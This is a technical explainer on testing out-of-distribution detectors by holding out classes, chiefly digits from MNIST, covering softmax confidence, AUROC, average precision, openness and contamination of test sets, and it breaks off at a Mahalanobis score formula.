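# Holding out whole classes to test out-of-distribution detectors, with handwritten digits as the main example

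## What does it mean to hold out a class?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image one label from a fixed list, after training on labelled examples. Alongside the classifier, an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores each input and flags it as unlike the training data when the score crosses a threshold. To test a detector, researchers need inputs that are unlike the training data, and a class holdout supplies them from a dataset they already have. They remove every example of one or more classes, train on the rest, and check whether the detector flags the removed examples at test time.

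In the simplest case, a neural network learns to read handwritten digits from images of 0 to 8, with no 9 in the training data. It has nine outputs, one per digit. When it is later shown a 9, it still returns one of those nine digits, because it has no tenth output and no way to decline. Sun and Dong (2023), in *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition*, treat this as inevitable in closed-set recognition, where the test is supposed to contain only the classes used in training. The answer may well be 4 or 7. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) shows 9s that a classifier misread as 4, 7 and 3, though that experiment had not held out the 9. Any answer will be wrong, and the user cannot tell from the label alone whether an image labelled 4 is a real 4 or a misread 9.

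### A detector made from the classifier's confidence

Research on OOD detection grew out of one simple baseline, according to the survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*. That baseline is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, took straight from the classifier's output. For each known digit k the network computes a raw number zₖ, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

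pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The nine probabilities add up to 1. The digit with the largest probability becomes the predicted label, and that probability is the MSP. With nine classes, the MSP ranges from 1/9 (about 0.11), when all nine probabilities are equal, to 1. The detector flags an input when its MSP is below the threshold.

For example, suppose a 9 produces a logit of 5 for the digit 4, 3 for the digit 7, and 0 for each of the other seven digits (the numbers are invented). The exponentials are about 148, 20 and seven 1s, which add up to 175, so the MSP is 148/175, or about 0.85. With a threshold of 0.9, the detector flags the image, and a person can look at it. If the logit for 4 had been 7, the MSP would have been about 0.98, and the detector would have accepted the image, leaving the 9 classified as a 4.

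Hendrycks and Gimpel cite this fast-growing exponential as a reason not to take softmax probabilities literally. Their digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. The MSP baseline still worked reasonably well because it depends only on how the images rank, and real digits usually received even higher confidence than noise. In about 90% of pairs of one digit and one noise image, the digit received the higher confidence.

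Sometimes no threshold on MSP can separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. *Safer Classification by Synthesis* (2017) mixed handwritten digits with images from Omniglot, a collection of other handwritten characters. The classifier gave 5,644 images a confidence of 1, to within the computer's numerical precision, and 343 of them were Omniglot characters. No threshold can catch those 343 without also rejecting the other 5,301. A low MSP is ambiguous too. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) argue that classifiers mix up uncertainty about which known label fits with uncertainty about whether the input belongs with the training data at all. A badly written 4 that could pass for a 7 may therefore get the same score as a held-out 9.

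### What MNIST contains

The digits in such experiments usually come from MNIST, a public dataset of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, traced the images to digits written by US Census Bureau employees and high school students. The makers of MNIST scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, then centred it by its centre of gravity in a greyscale image of 28 by 28. Each digit has roughly 6,000 training images (*Explorations of the Softmax Space*, 2025). Holding out the 9 therefore leaves about 54,000 images for training, and a test set of about 9,000 known digits and 1,000 nines.

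MNIST is useful for a class holdout because the same groups of people wrote all ten digits and the same code processed them, so a 9 differs from the other digits in its shape and in little else. Small differences in processing can greatly affect a network's performance. Yadav and Bottou found a rounding error in the original centring step that leaves the average digit half a pixel off centre, and training on correctly centred images gave substantially worse results on the standard test set. If the 9s had come from another collection, a detector might have responded to a difference like that instead of to their shape.

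### Known classes, unknown classes and two kinds of shift

The model trains on labeled examples of the known classes, while unknown classes appear only at test time. In the running example, 0 to 8 are known and 9 is unknown. The 9s are called unknown because the model hasn't trained on them, but the researcher has their labels and uses them to score the detector. Researchers can also hold out several digits at once, or keep only one as known. In each case they choose what to remove from the training set by label, whereas a similarity-based holdout removes samples because of how they look, whatever their label.

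Open-set recognition is the task of classifying inputs from known classes and rejecting inputs from unknown ones. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) describe a model that trains on K of a dataset's N classes and is tested on all N. With one of the ten digits held out, K is 9 and N is 10.

Researchers often use the terms "anomaly detection", "open-set recognition" and "OOD detection" interchangeably. Anomaly detection treats all the known data as a single "normal" group and flags departures from it, without having to tell the known classes apart. Open-set recognition and OOD detection also require the model to label the known classes correctly, and they differ mainly in how researchers test them. Tests of open-set recognition typically split one dataset by class, while tests of OOD detection usually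 use other datasets as the unknown data.

Test inputs can differ from training inputs in content or appearance. A semantic shift changes what the input is, for example by introducing a class that was absent from training, so the distribution of labels, P(Y), includes new labels. A covariate shift changes how the input looks but not its correct label, so the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while P(Y|X), the distribution of labels given the input, does not. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then runs at night. For a model trained on the digits 0 to 8, a blurred scan of a 3 is a covariate shift, and a 9 is a semantic one. A new class also changes P(X), so the two shifts are distinguished by whether one of the nine training labels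 is still correct.

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag a covariate shift. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, argue that a classifier should cope with changes in cameras or image compression, and that only a change of meaning should be flagged. The survey by Yang and colleagues also focuses on semantic shift, but allows exceptions for high-risk work such as medical imaging, where a model may do better to refuse any input that departs from its training data. Holding out a class of MNIST tests semantic shift almost alone, so it suits the first view but leaves the medical case largely untested.

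Researchers also sort unknown data by how hard they are to detect. Near-OOD data closely resemble the known classes and far-OOD data hardly do, but researchers judge resemblance in different ways. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) compares the classes themselves, so wolves are near-OOD for a model trained to recognize dogs. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) use the type of shift in *OpenOOD*, a benchmark that compares detectors under common settings. Their near-OOD data differ from the known data only semantically, while their far-OOD data also have an obvious covariate shift. *COOkeD* (2025) makes the same distinction.

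The choice of definition affects how one reads a result. A held-out digit is near-OOD on either definition, but sources differ on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The benchmark counts it as near-OOD for MNIST because the background style is similar, and counts colour photographs of objects as far. *Deep Gaussian Mixture Ensembles* (2023) calls the same clothing pictures unrelated data. It tests networks trained on every digit except 4 by measuring the entropy of their predictions, which is high when the probability is spread over many labels. With the paper's proposed method, entropy was lowest on the known digits, slightly higher on the 4s and highest on the clothing. The known digits were the training images themselves, on which networks tend to be most confident, so even the slight gap between them and the 4s may overstate how well the method detects a new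 digit.

### Scoring a detector

A detector's results depend on its threshold, but the most common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not require choosing one. The curve plots the share of unknown inputs flagged against the share of known inputs flagged by mistake, across all thresholds. The area under it equals the chance that a random unknown input ranks as more anomalous than a random known one. With MSP, "more anomalous" means lower confidence.

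Suppose four known inputs have confidences of 0.99, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and two unknown inputs have 0.90 and 0.55. Pairing each known input with each unknown input gives eight pairs. "Yes" marks the pairs in which the unknown input has the lower confidence.

| | Known, 0.99 | Known, 0.95 | Known, 0.80 | Known, 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, 0.90 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Unknown, 0.55 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

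Six of the eight pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 6/8, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Yang and colleagues report an AUROC of 96.2% for MSP on MNIST with six digits known and four unknown, averaged over five splits.

AUROC takes no account of how rare the unknown inputs are. Average precision does. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are unknown, and recall is the share of unknown inputs that the detector flags. As the threshold loosens and more inputs fall on the flagged side, average precision adds up the precision P at each step, weighted by how much the recall R has risen since the step before:

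AP = Σₖ Pₖ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁)

In the example, the detector first flags the input at 0.55, which is unknown, so precision is 1 and recall rises from 0 to 0.5. The next two flags, at 0.60 and 0.80, are false alarms and leave recall at 0.5. The fourth, at 0.90, brings recall to 1, and precision is 0.5 because two of the four flags are correct. Average precision is therefore 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which matches the AUROC only by coincidence. If we double the known inputs, so that each of their four confidences occurs twice, the AUROC is still 0.75. Average precision falls to 0.67, because four false alarms now come before the second unknown input and only two of six flags are correct.

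A detector that guesses at random has an average precision roughly equal to the share of unknown inputs in the test set. That is a third in the first version of the example, a fifth in the second, and around a tenth when 9 is the only unknown digit in MNIST. An average precision of 0.5 is therefore well above guessing in the MNIST test, but about the same as guessing when half the inputs are unknown. Ahmed and Courville reported average precision and not AUROC because, they argued, AUROC makes detectors look too good when known inputs far outnumber unknown ones.

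Someone who runs a detector will probably want to know how well it works at a tolerable rate of false alarms. The true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate measures this. It is the share of unknown inputs the detector catches when the threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 5% of known inputs. With the digit 9 held out, this allows about 450 false alarms among the 9,000 known test digits. In the small example, a single false alarm would give a false positive rate of 25%, so the threshold has to be just below 0.60, where the detector catches one of the two unknown inputs, or 50%.

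Papers often treat the known inputs as the positive class, which swaps the meanings of "positive" and "negative". The FPR@95 in *OpenOOD* is the share of unknown inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the known ones. Subtracting it from 1 gives the true positive rate described here.

### Why a removed class has to stand in

All these measures need examples of unknown inputs, but a detector is meant for inputs that its builders did not expect. Hodge and colleagues point out that the environment in which a system will operate may be underspecified or unknown at design time. Salehi and colleagues say that modelling all the distributions that unknown data might follow is intractable, so a designer cannot describe every possibility in advance. If the builders of a digit reader could foresee a symbol and collect examples of it, they could add it to the training data as a tenth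 class, and it would no longer be unknown.

Removing a class from the training data gets around this problem because the researcher still has examples of it to test the model with. Ahmed and Courville, who design their tests on the assumption that no examples of real anomalies are available, mention online tools that identify species from naturalists' photographs. Such a tool should refer a photograph to an expert when the species may be new to it. A researcher can test this by removing the garden spider's photographs and label from the training data, then using those photographs in the test set in place of an undiscovered species, which can't be photographed for the test.

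## How are the digits divided into known and unknown?

A class holdout on MNIST follows the same steps whichever digits the researcher holds out:

1. Choose which digits are known and which are unknown, either at random or by taking each digit in turn.
2. Remove every image of the unknown digits from the training data and from the validation data, which are the images set aside for tuning the model.
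3. Renumber the labels of the remaining digits to match the classifier's outputs.
4. Train the classifier and the detector on the known digits.
5. Score a test set that mixes unknown digits with known ones, using images that the model did not train on.
6. Repeat with other digits held out, and average the results.

Researchers use the validation data to decide when to stop training, which settings to keep and sometimes where to put the threshold. If the 9s stay in the validation data, researchers will pick settings that happen to catch 9s, and the test will no longer measure how well the detector handles a digit it wasn't prepared for. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) compares only methods that use no extra data for training or for choosing between models, which excludes any detector whose designers used real unknown images to choose the final model.

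The known digits are renumbered to match the classifier's outputs. A classifier for six digits has six outputs, numbered 0 to 5, so if the known digits are 0, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, the label of the 9 becomes 5. Holding out only the 9 requires no renumbering. The unknown digits all share one label at test time, so the detector does not have to tell an unknown 1 from an unknown 7. *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images* (Neal, Olson and colleagues, 2018) describes a test with M classes, K of them known, in which every image from the other M − K classes should receive the label K + 1.

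Neal and colleagues take the test images of both known and unknown digits from the dataset's own test set, so the roughly 6,000 training images of each unknown digit go unused. A researcher could add these to the test, since the model has never seen them, but that would change the mix of known and unknown images. Neal and colleagues also report closed-set accuracy, the share of known-class test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with detection switched off. This accuracy would be low for a method that detects unknown digits well but classifies known ones badly.

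### The designs in use

Ten digits can be divided into a known group and an unknown group in 1,022 ways, but researchers use only a few kinds of division. Some keep all ten digits as known and take the unknown images from other sources.

| Design | Known digits | Unknown digits | Possible splits | Splits usually run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-class-out | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Six known, four unknown | 6 | 4 | 210 | 5 |
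| One fixed split, such as 0–4 against 5–9 | 5 | 5 | 252 | 1 |
| One-known-class | 1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Digits against another dataset | 10 | none | 1 | 1 |

Testing on classes that were absent from training is older than any of these MNIST designs. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the first formal definition of open-set recognition, at a time when almost all computer vision experiments used the same classes for training and testing. Under this definition, a model learns one class of interest from positive examples and negative examples of other known classes, and the test adds classes that were absent from training. The model has to limit both its errors on the training data and its "open space risk", the share of the region it labels as positive that lies far from any training example. The paper illustrates this risk with a linear classifier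 that separates dogs from frogs and birds. The classifier labels everything on one side of a boundary as a dog, including a raccoon that falls on that side, however far it lies from the dogs in the training data.

The split into six known and four unknown digits is part of a suite of tests that Vaze and colleagues credit to Neal and colleagues. The suite splits three ten-class datasets this way: MNIST, SVHN (street-view house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). Researchers usually average results over five random splits of each dataset. On MNIST, Neal and colleagues report an AUROC of 97.8% for MSP and 98.8% for their own method, which trains on synthetic images that resemble known digits but belong to no known class.

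Five splits are a small sample of the 210 possible. Each digit has a 40% chance of being unknown in any one split, so the chance that it is never unknown in five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. So on average, nearly one of the ten digits is never unknown. The design also gives hard cases less weight, because many splits don't include them. If a detector's main weakness is mixing up 4 and 9, a split exposes it only when one of the two is known and the other unknown, which is true of 112 of the 210 splits.

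Two papers can therefore follow the same design but hold out different digits. *Class Anchor Clustering* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2020) and *Open-Set Recognition Using Intra-Class Splitting* (Schlachter, Liao and Yang, 2019) each use five random splits, while Vaze and colleagues reuse the splits of an earlier paper. Yang and colleagues report 96.2% for MSP with six digits known, 1.6 points below the figure in Neal and colleagues. We cannot tell from the two averages alone how much of that gap comes from the splits and how much from the networks. How many splits a comparison needs is discussed later.

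Leave-one-class-out needs no random draw to choose the unknown digits, because each digit is the unknown one exactly once. *Efficient GAN-Based Anomaly Detection* (Zenati et al., 2018) and *GANomaly* (Akcay et al., 2018) tested detectors on MNIST this way. Both used detectors built from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones.

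The one-known-class design also has ten splits, but in each one the model trains on a single digit and the other nine are unknown. It is far more common in anomaly detection than leave-one-class-out. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, call it "ubiquitous" and trace its status as a standard test to a 2013 recommendation by Emmott and colleagues.

A fixed split takes one training run per method and gives every paper the same task. Neal and colleagues illustrate their method on house numbers with 0 to 4 known and 5 to 9 unknown. But the result describes only one of the 252 ways to choose five known digits from ten, and splitting the digits in numerical order does not make that choice typical. The suite also has a test that fixes only the known classes. The model trains on the four CIFAR-10 classes that are not animals, and the unknown data are 10 or 50 animal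 classes drawn at random from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes.

The last design holds out no digits. In *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning* (2021), all ten digits are known, and the unknown data come in three sets of 10,000 images: characters from Omniglot, pure noise, and MNIST digits laid over noise. Omniglot has 1,623 characters from many alphabets, so that set tests whether a detector can tell digits from letters. The noisy digits are an odd choice of unknown class, because laying a 3 over noise changes the image but not its class, which is only a covariate shift. *Conditional Gaussian Distribution Learning for Open Set Recognition* (2020) uses both this design and the split into six known and four unknown digits.

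### Openness

Researchers often describe a split by its openness, a number computed from the counts of known and unknown classes. Scheirer and colleagues introduced it with this formula:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

The target classes are those the model should identify, and the testing classes are all those that appear in the test. When six of the ten digits are known, there are six training classes, six target classes and ten testing classes, so openness is 1 − √(12/16), or 13.4%. Miller and colleagues report this value for MNIST. If all ten digits are known and the test contains nothing else, openness is 0. Scheirer and colleagues took the square root so that openness would rise gradually as classes are added, rather than approach 100% after only a moderate number.

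Schlachter and colleagues use a different formula, which they attribute to Neal and colleagues:

openness = 1 − √(N/M)

Here N is the number of known classes and M the number of classes in the test. For the same six digits out of ten, this gives 1 − √(6/10), or 22.5%. Scheirer and colleagues compare the number of training classes with the average of the numbers of testing and target classes, which is 8 in this example. The second formula compares it with the number of testing classes alone, which is 10, so it gives a higher value whenever any class is unknown.

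| Design | Known digits | Openness, Scheirer and colleagues | Openness, Schlachter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-class-out | 9 | 2.7% | 5.1% |
| Six known, four unknown | 6 | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Five known, five unknown | 5 | 18.4% | 29.3% |
| One-known-class | 1 | 57.4% | 68.4% |

Both formulas put the designs in the same order, so either works within one paper, but comparisons between papers that use different formulas can mislead. A reader who sees 18.4% in one paper and 22.5% in another would think the second test is more open, although it has four unknown digits and the first has five. The original formula can also produce values outside the range of 0 to 100% that Scheirer and colleagues give for it. If a model trains on six digits but has to identify only one of them, the single target class makes openness 1 − √(12/11), or about −4%. Reporting the class counts is safer.

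Openness is a poor guide to difficulty because it ignores which classes are unknown. Miller and colleagues note that difficulty also depends on how similar the known and unknown classes look. Vaze and colleagues ran tests with 1,000 known classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they increased the number of unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000, AUROC fell by only about 0.6%, although openness by the original formula rose from 18% to 59%. When they kept 1,000 unknown classes but chose ones closer in meaning to the known classes, openness did not change and AUROC fell by 5 to 6%.

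Schlachter and colleagues found much the same as Vaze and colleagues, on a smaller scale. They trained on six CIFAR-10 classes and raised the number of unknown classes in steps from 20 to 200, which increased openness by their formula from 52% to 83%. All three methods they compared stayed stable. However, the unknown classes came from two different datasets, so the number of classes was not the only thing that changed.

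### How the design changes precision

The number of unknown digits also determines how many unknown images the test contains, which strongly affects precision. Suppose the test set has 1,000 images of each digit, and a detector flags 90% of the unknown images and wrongly flags 10% of the known ones. The last column of the table gives the precision of a detector that flags images at random.

| Unknown digits | Unknown images caught | Known images flagged | Precision | Precision when guessing |
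|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 of 1,000 | 900 of 9,000 | 50% | 10% |
| 4 | 3,600 of 4,000 | 600 of 6,000 | 86% | 40% |
| 9 | 8,100 of 9,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 99% | 90% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows because its two rates don't change. Precision rises from 50% to 99% only because there are more unknown images to catch and fewer known ones to flag by mistake. The detector's advantage over guessing shrinks, from five times the precision of a guess with one unknown digit to only 1.1 times with nine. In the one-known-class design, a reported precision of 90% is therefore no better than chance.

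The ratio of known to unknown images can change even within one design. If a researcher holds out the 9 and adds its 6,000 unused training images to the test, the test has about 7,000 unknown images and 9,000 known ones. The same detector then catches 6,300 of the unknown images and raises 900 false alarms, so its precision is 87.5% instead of 50%. A reader who knows only that the 9 was the unknown digit cannot tell which precision to expect.

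Some papers fix the proportions instead. *Conditional Gaussian Distribution Learning for Open Set Recognition* tests MNIST against other datasets, using 10,000 images from each unknown set to match the size of the MNIST test set. At this 1:1 ratio, the detector in the example would have a precision of 90%. The paper reports the F1-score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over eleven classes, the ten digits and "unknown". This score also depends on the ratio, so the paper's values can't be compared with F1-scores from tests that use a different one.

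Schlachter and colleagues avoid this problem by using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of known images that the model accepts and labels correctly and the share of unknown images that it rejects. For the detector in the example, balanced accuracy would be 90% in every row of the table, as long as the classifier makes no mistakes on the known digits it accepts. AUROC does not depend on the mix of known and unknown images either.

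The precisions above don't predict what a user would see, because precision depends on how common unknown inputs are. Neal and colleagues point out that nobody knows during training how common they will be later. If one input in a hundred were unknown, the same detector would have a precision of about 8%.

### One known digit or nine

Leave-one-class-out and the one-known-class design both have ten splits, one per digit, but they favour different detectors. In the one-known-class design, the known images are all variations on one shape, so a detector can do well by learning what is typical of that shape. Leave-one-class-out has nine known digits, so no single image is typical of all the known data. The known images form nine separate groups, and images of the unknown digit may lie between them.

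Deep SVDD, a widely used anomaly detector, shows why this matters. It trains a network φ to map the n known images as close as possible to a single point c:

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖²

At test time, the anomaly score is the squared distance from the centre c. Suppose the network turns each image into one number, and puts 4s at 0, 9s at 5 and 7s at 10. If 4 is the only known digit, the best centre is 0. The 9s are 5 away and the 7s are 10 away, so the detector ranks both as more anomalous than any 4. If 4 and 7 are both known, in equal numbers, the best single centre is 5, where the 9s are. The 9s then get lower anomaly scores than any known image, so the AUROC is 0. A detector with a separate centre for each known digit would still find the 9s, because they are 5 away from the nearest centre and every known image is at a centre.

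The real Deep SVDD is less limited than this, because training also changes φ and can move all the known digits towards the centre. To do so, the network has to discard the differences between a 4 and a 7, and it may then also discard the features that distinguish a 9.

MSP relies on a classifier, so it needs at least two known classes. With one known digit, the network has one output, and softmax gives exp(z)/exp(z) = 1 for every image, known or unknown, so all the scores are tied and the AUROC is 0.5. With nine known digits, the classifier has many labelled classes to learn from. According to Liznerski and colleagues, when labels for the known classes exist, anomaly detectors that ignore them typically do worse than detectors that use them. The one-known-class design therefore suits a task such as inspecting a single product for defects. Leave-one-class-out is closer to the task of a digit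 reader that must still tell its known digits apart.

Liznerski and colleagues ran both designs on CIFAR-10. They pooled the nine known classes of each leave-one-class-out split into one "normal" class, so most of their detectors did not use the separate labels. Several of the detectors were trained with some examples labelled as unknown, a method called outlier exposure. Those examples came from a huge collection of small web images with the CIFAR images removed.

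Hypersphere classification extends Deep SVDD to such data. With the centre at 0, an image x contributes one of two terms to the quantity that training minimises:

- known image: ‖φ(x)‖²
- training outlier: −log(1 − exp(−‖φ(x)‖²))

The first term is small near the centre and the second is small far from it, so training pulls known images towards the centre and pushes outliers away. Deep SAD, an earlier detector, does the same with a different formula. The binary classifier learns to separate known images from outliers without using a centre. Other researchers trained the CLIP model on 400 million pairs of images and texts, and it needs no further training here. It compares each image with a phrase for every known class, such as "a photo of a dog", and with "a photo of something".

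| Detector | Training outliers | AUROC, one known class | AUROC, one class left out | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | no | 64.8% | 52.2% | 12.6 |
| Deep SAD | yes | 94.5% | 84.2% | 10.3 |
| Hypersphere classification | yes | 95.9% | 84.8% | 11.1 |
| Binary classifier | yes | 96.1% | 86.6% | 9.5 |
| CLIP | no | 98.5% | 92.2% | 6.3 |
| CLIP, further trained with outliers | yes | 99.6% | 98.4% | 1.2 |

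Every detector did worse with one class left out, although that design is by far the less open of the two by the openness measure. Deep SVDD, which has one centre and trains without outliers, fell almost to chance, but its figure for one known class comes from an earlier paper, so that drop is less exact than the others. Hypersphere classification nearly matched the binary classifier with one known class but was 1.8 points behind with nine. CLIP's score fell less, perhaps because its phrases included the names of all nine known classes, which the other untuned detectors did not have. Liznerski and colleagues also found that detectors needed more training outliers to do well when one class was left out.

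A class can be easy in one design and hard in the other. The binary classifier scored 97.1%, above average, when deer was the only known class, but 77.0%, the lowest of the ten, when deer was the only unknown class. Learning what deer look like is evidently a different task from recognizing deer as unfamiliar after training on horses, dogs and seven other classes.

The choice of design can reverse the ranking of two detectors. On a set of 30 ImageNet classes, the binary classifier scored 97.7% and Deep SAD 96.7% with one class known, but with one class left out the binary classifier scored 88.2% and Deep SAD 88.8%. The reversal is tentative, because the second gap is small and the leave-one-class-out averages rest on two training runs per class, compared with ten for most of the other averages. It contradicts the paper's statement that the binary classifier is the best method in leave-one-class-out.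 That statement holds for CIFAR-10 among the detectors that do not build on CLIP.

On MNIST, Liznerski and colleagues ran only the one-known-class design. Deep SVDD averaged 95.8% over the ten digits without outliers, though a summary in the same paper gives 97.6%. The binary classifier reached 98.4% with outliers from EMNIST, an extension of MNIST that includes handwritten letters. CLIP, which is strong on photographs, scored only 59.0%. Results on CIFAR-10 are therefore a weak basis for predicting how these detectors would rank with one digit left out, or how far Deep SVDD's score would fall.

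## Why leave out a class instead of testing on a different dataset?

Leave-one-class-out on MNIST takes ten training runs, while testing on a different dataset takes only one, because researchers can train a classifier on all ten digits and then test it on clothing, letters or noise. Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reviewed 63 papers from 2015 to 2021 and found that most took their unknown data from other datasets. MNIST appeared in 56% of the papers, and it was used as unknown data almost as often as known data.

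Testing on a different dataset is easier, but Ahmed and Courville argue that two datasets differ in much more than the objects they show. Different people collected them, and different code cropped, resized and compressed the images. Many researchers train detectors on CIFAR-10 and test them on noise, scenes or house numbers. These images differ so much from CIFAR-10 in brightness, contrast and texture that a detector can pick them out without recognizing a new kind of object. Better scores on such tests may only mean that detectors have become better at telling datasets apart.

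The same could happen with digits. A rule that counts bright pixels would flag many of the coats and shirts in Fashion-MNIST, because a coat fills more of the frame than a pen stroke does. The rule would be nearly useless for detecting a held-out 9, which has about as many bright pixels as a 4.

### A detector that looks only at pixel values

Ahmed and Courville built a detector of this crude kind for CIFAR-10. It models the pixel values in each colour channel as a mixture of three Gaussians, or bell curves:

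p(v) = w₁N(v; μ₁, σ₁²) + w₂N(v; μ₂, σ₂²) + w₃N(v; μ₃, σ₃²)

Here v is a pixel's value, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ sum to 1. An image counts as anomalous when its pixel values are unlikely under this model, which contains no information about shapes or objects.

| Unknown data | Average precision |
|---|---|
| TinyImageNet (objects), cropped | 96.8% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 99.0% |
| LSUN (scenes), cropped | 58.1% |
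| LSUN, resized | 99.8% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 99.2% |
| One CIFAR-10 class held out, average of ten | 11.2% |

Random guessing would score about 10% in the last row, but about 50% in a test with equal numbers of known and unknown images. Even allowing for this difference, the pixel detector was close to perfect on four of the five outside datasets and barely better than guessing on the held-out classes. MSP averaged 34.9% on the held-out classes, so a classifier's confidence provides some information about new objects that pixel values don't.

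The score on cropped LSUN is low because most of its images are patches of nearly uniform colour, and a likelihood model can rate such patches as more typical than its own training images. Suppose the training pixels follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that the log-density of a value v is −0.92 − v²/2. Over the training pixels, v² averages 1, so the average log-density is −1.42. In a flat patch with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1, v² averages 0.01 and the average log-density is about −0.92. The detector therefore ranks the patch as more typical than the training data. When Ahmed and Courville instead scored images by the strength of their edges, which requires no recognition of objects, average precision on this set rose to about 87.5%.

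These baselines show that a detector can pass the tests by a shortcut, but not whether published detectors do. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, looked for signs of the shortcut inside a classifier. They trained a network on four CIFAR-10 classes and recorded the strongest activation after each of its four blocks of layers. Images from the other six classes produced much the same activations as known images in the early blocks, which respond to edges and textures, and differed only in later blocks. Images from some other datasets, including the house numbers, already differed in the early blocks. A detector that uses those early layers may therefore exploit low-level differences between datasets.

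### Leave-one-class-out as the default

Ahmed and Courville recommend leave-one-class-out as the default test of anomaly detection in object recognition. The known and unknown images then share most quirks of how they were collected. They also prefer it to a single fixed split, which might favor a detector that exploits some quirk of the chosen classes. They advise against using only one known class because, in practice, a model of a single class usually has to detect subtle variations of one object, while this design tests it on entirely different objects.

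The recommendation assumes that whether an input is anomalous depends on the task. A kitchen with a bed in the middle is anomalous for a program that labels scenes, but a program that labels objects should still recognize the bed. If the kitchen made it less confident, it would be relying too much on the background. On this view, "unlike the training data" means little without specifying which differences matter for the task, and in a class holdout the difference that matters is the label.

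CIFAR-10 classes such as ship and frog are very different, so Ahmed and Courville added harder tests from ImageNet. They held out one class at a time from groups of hounds, cars, snakes, spiders and fungi. The spider group has six classes, so guessing gives an average precision of 16.7%, and MSP averaged only 21.2%. On the fungi, where guessing also gives 16.7%, MSP scored 42.6%.

Leaving out a class does not remove every shortcut. Ahmed and Courville point out that ringneck snakes are small and usually appear in someone's hand, and that race cars usually appear on race tracks. A detector could flag a snake image because of the hand, without using the snake at all. MNIST has no such backgrounds, but a 1 takes less ink than most digits, so when the 1 is held out, even a rule that only counts inked pixels might detect it well.

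### Known objects in the unknown data

A different dataset may contain some of the known classes. TinyImageNet includes dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are also CIFAR-10 classes. If a detector trained on CIFAR-10 accepts one of these dogs, the test counts a correct decision as a mistake.

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) measured how common this is when the known classes are the 1,000 in ImageNet-1K, the standard version of ImageNet. They counted an image as OOD only if it showed no object from any of those classes, even in the background. They inspected 400 random images from each of twelve test sets, eight of which appear here.

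| Test set | What it contains | Images showing a known class |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Scenes | 59.5% |
| Species | Animals, plants and fungi | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | Other ImageNet classes | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | Other ImageNet classes | 41.6% |
| Textures | Objects with marked patterns | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | Other ImageNet classes | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Images that people had labelled as OOD | 4.9% |
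| iNaturalist plants | Plant species | 2.5% |

Some of this contamination comes from overlapping labels. Places has a class called "hayfield", and "hay" is a known class. Comparing the two lists of classes can reveal such cases, but many known objects appear in images whose labels don't mention them. Pictures labelled "striped" often show zebras, and pictures of table knives may include a plate. Even after an earlier group removed four overlapping classes from Textures, about 20% of the remaining images still showed a known class.

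Contamination can penalize the better model. In one example, a photograph of a flying fox, an unknown class, has oranges in the background, and "orange" is a known class. A strong vision transformer confidently recognized the oranges, which counted as an error because the image was supposed to be rejected as unknown. An older network mistook the flying fox for a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was low enough to count as a correct rejection.

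Known objects in supposedly unknown images also limit the score that even a perfect detector could reach. Suppose such a detector accepts 95% of images with a known object and rejects all the others. On Species, 57% of the supposedly unknown images contain a known object, so the detector would accept 0.95 × 57%, or about 54%, of the test set. Its FPR@95 would be about 54% instead of 0.

Bitterwolf and colleagues compared two detectors before and after removing the contaminated images. One was MSP. The other was the Mahalanobis detector, which takes the features φ(x) that a network computes for an image and measures how far they lie from the average features μₖ of the nearest known class:

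score(x) = minₖ (φ(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μₖ)

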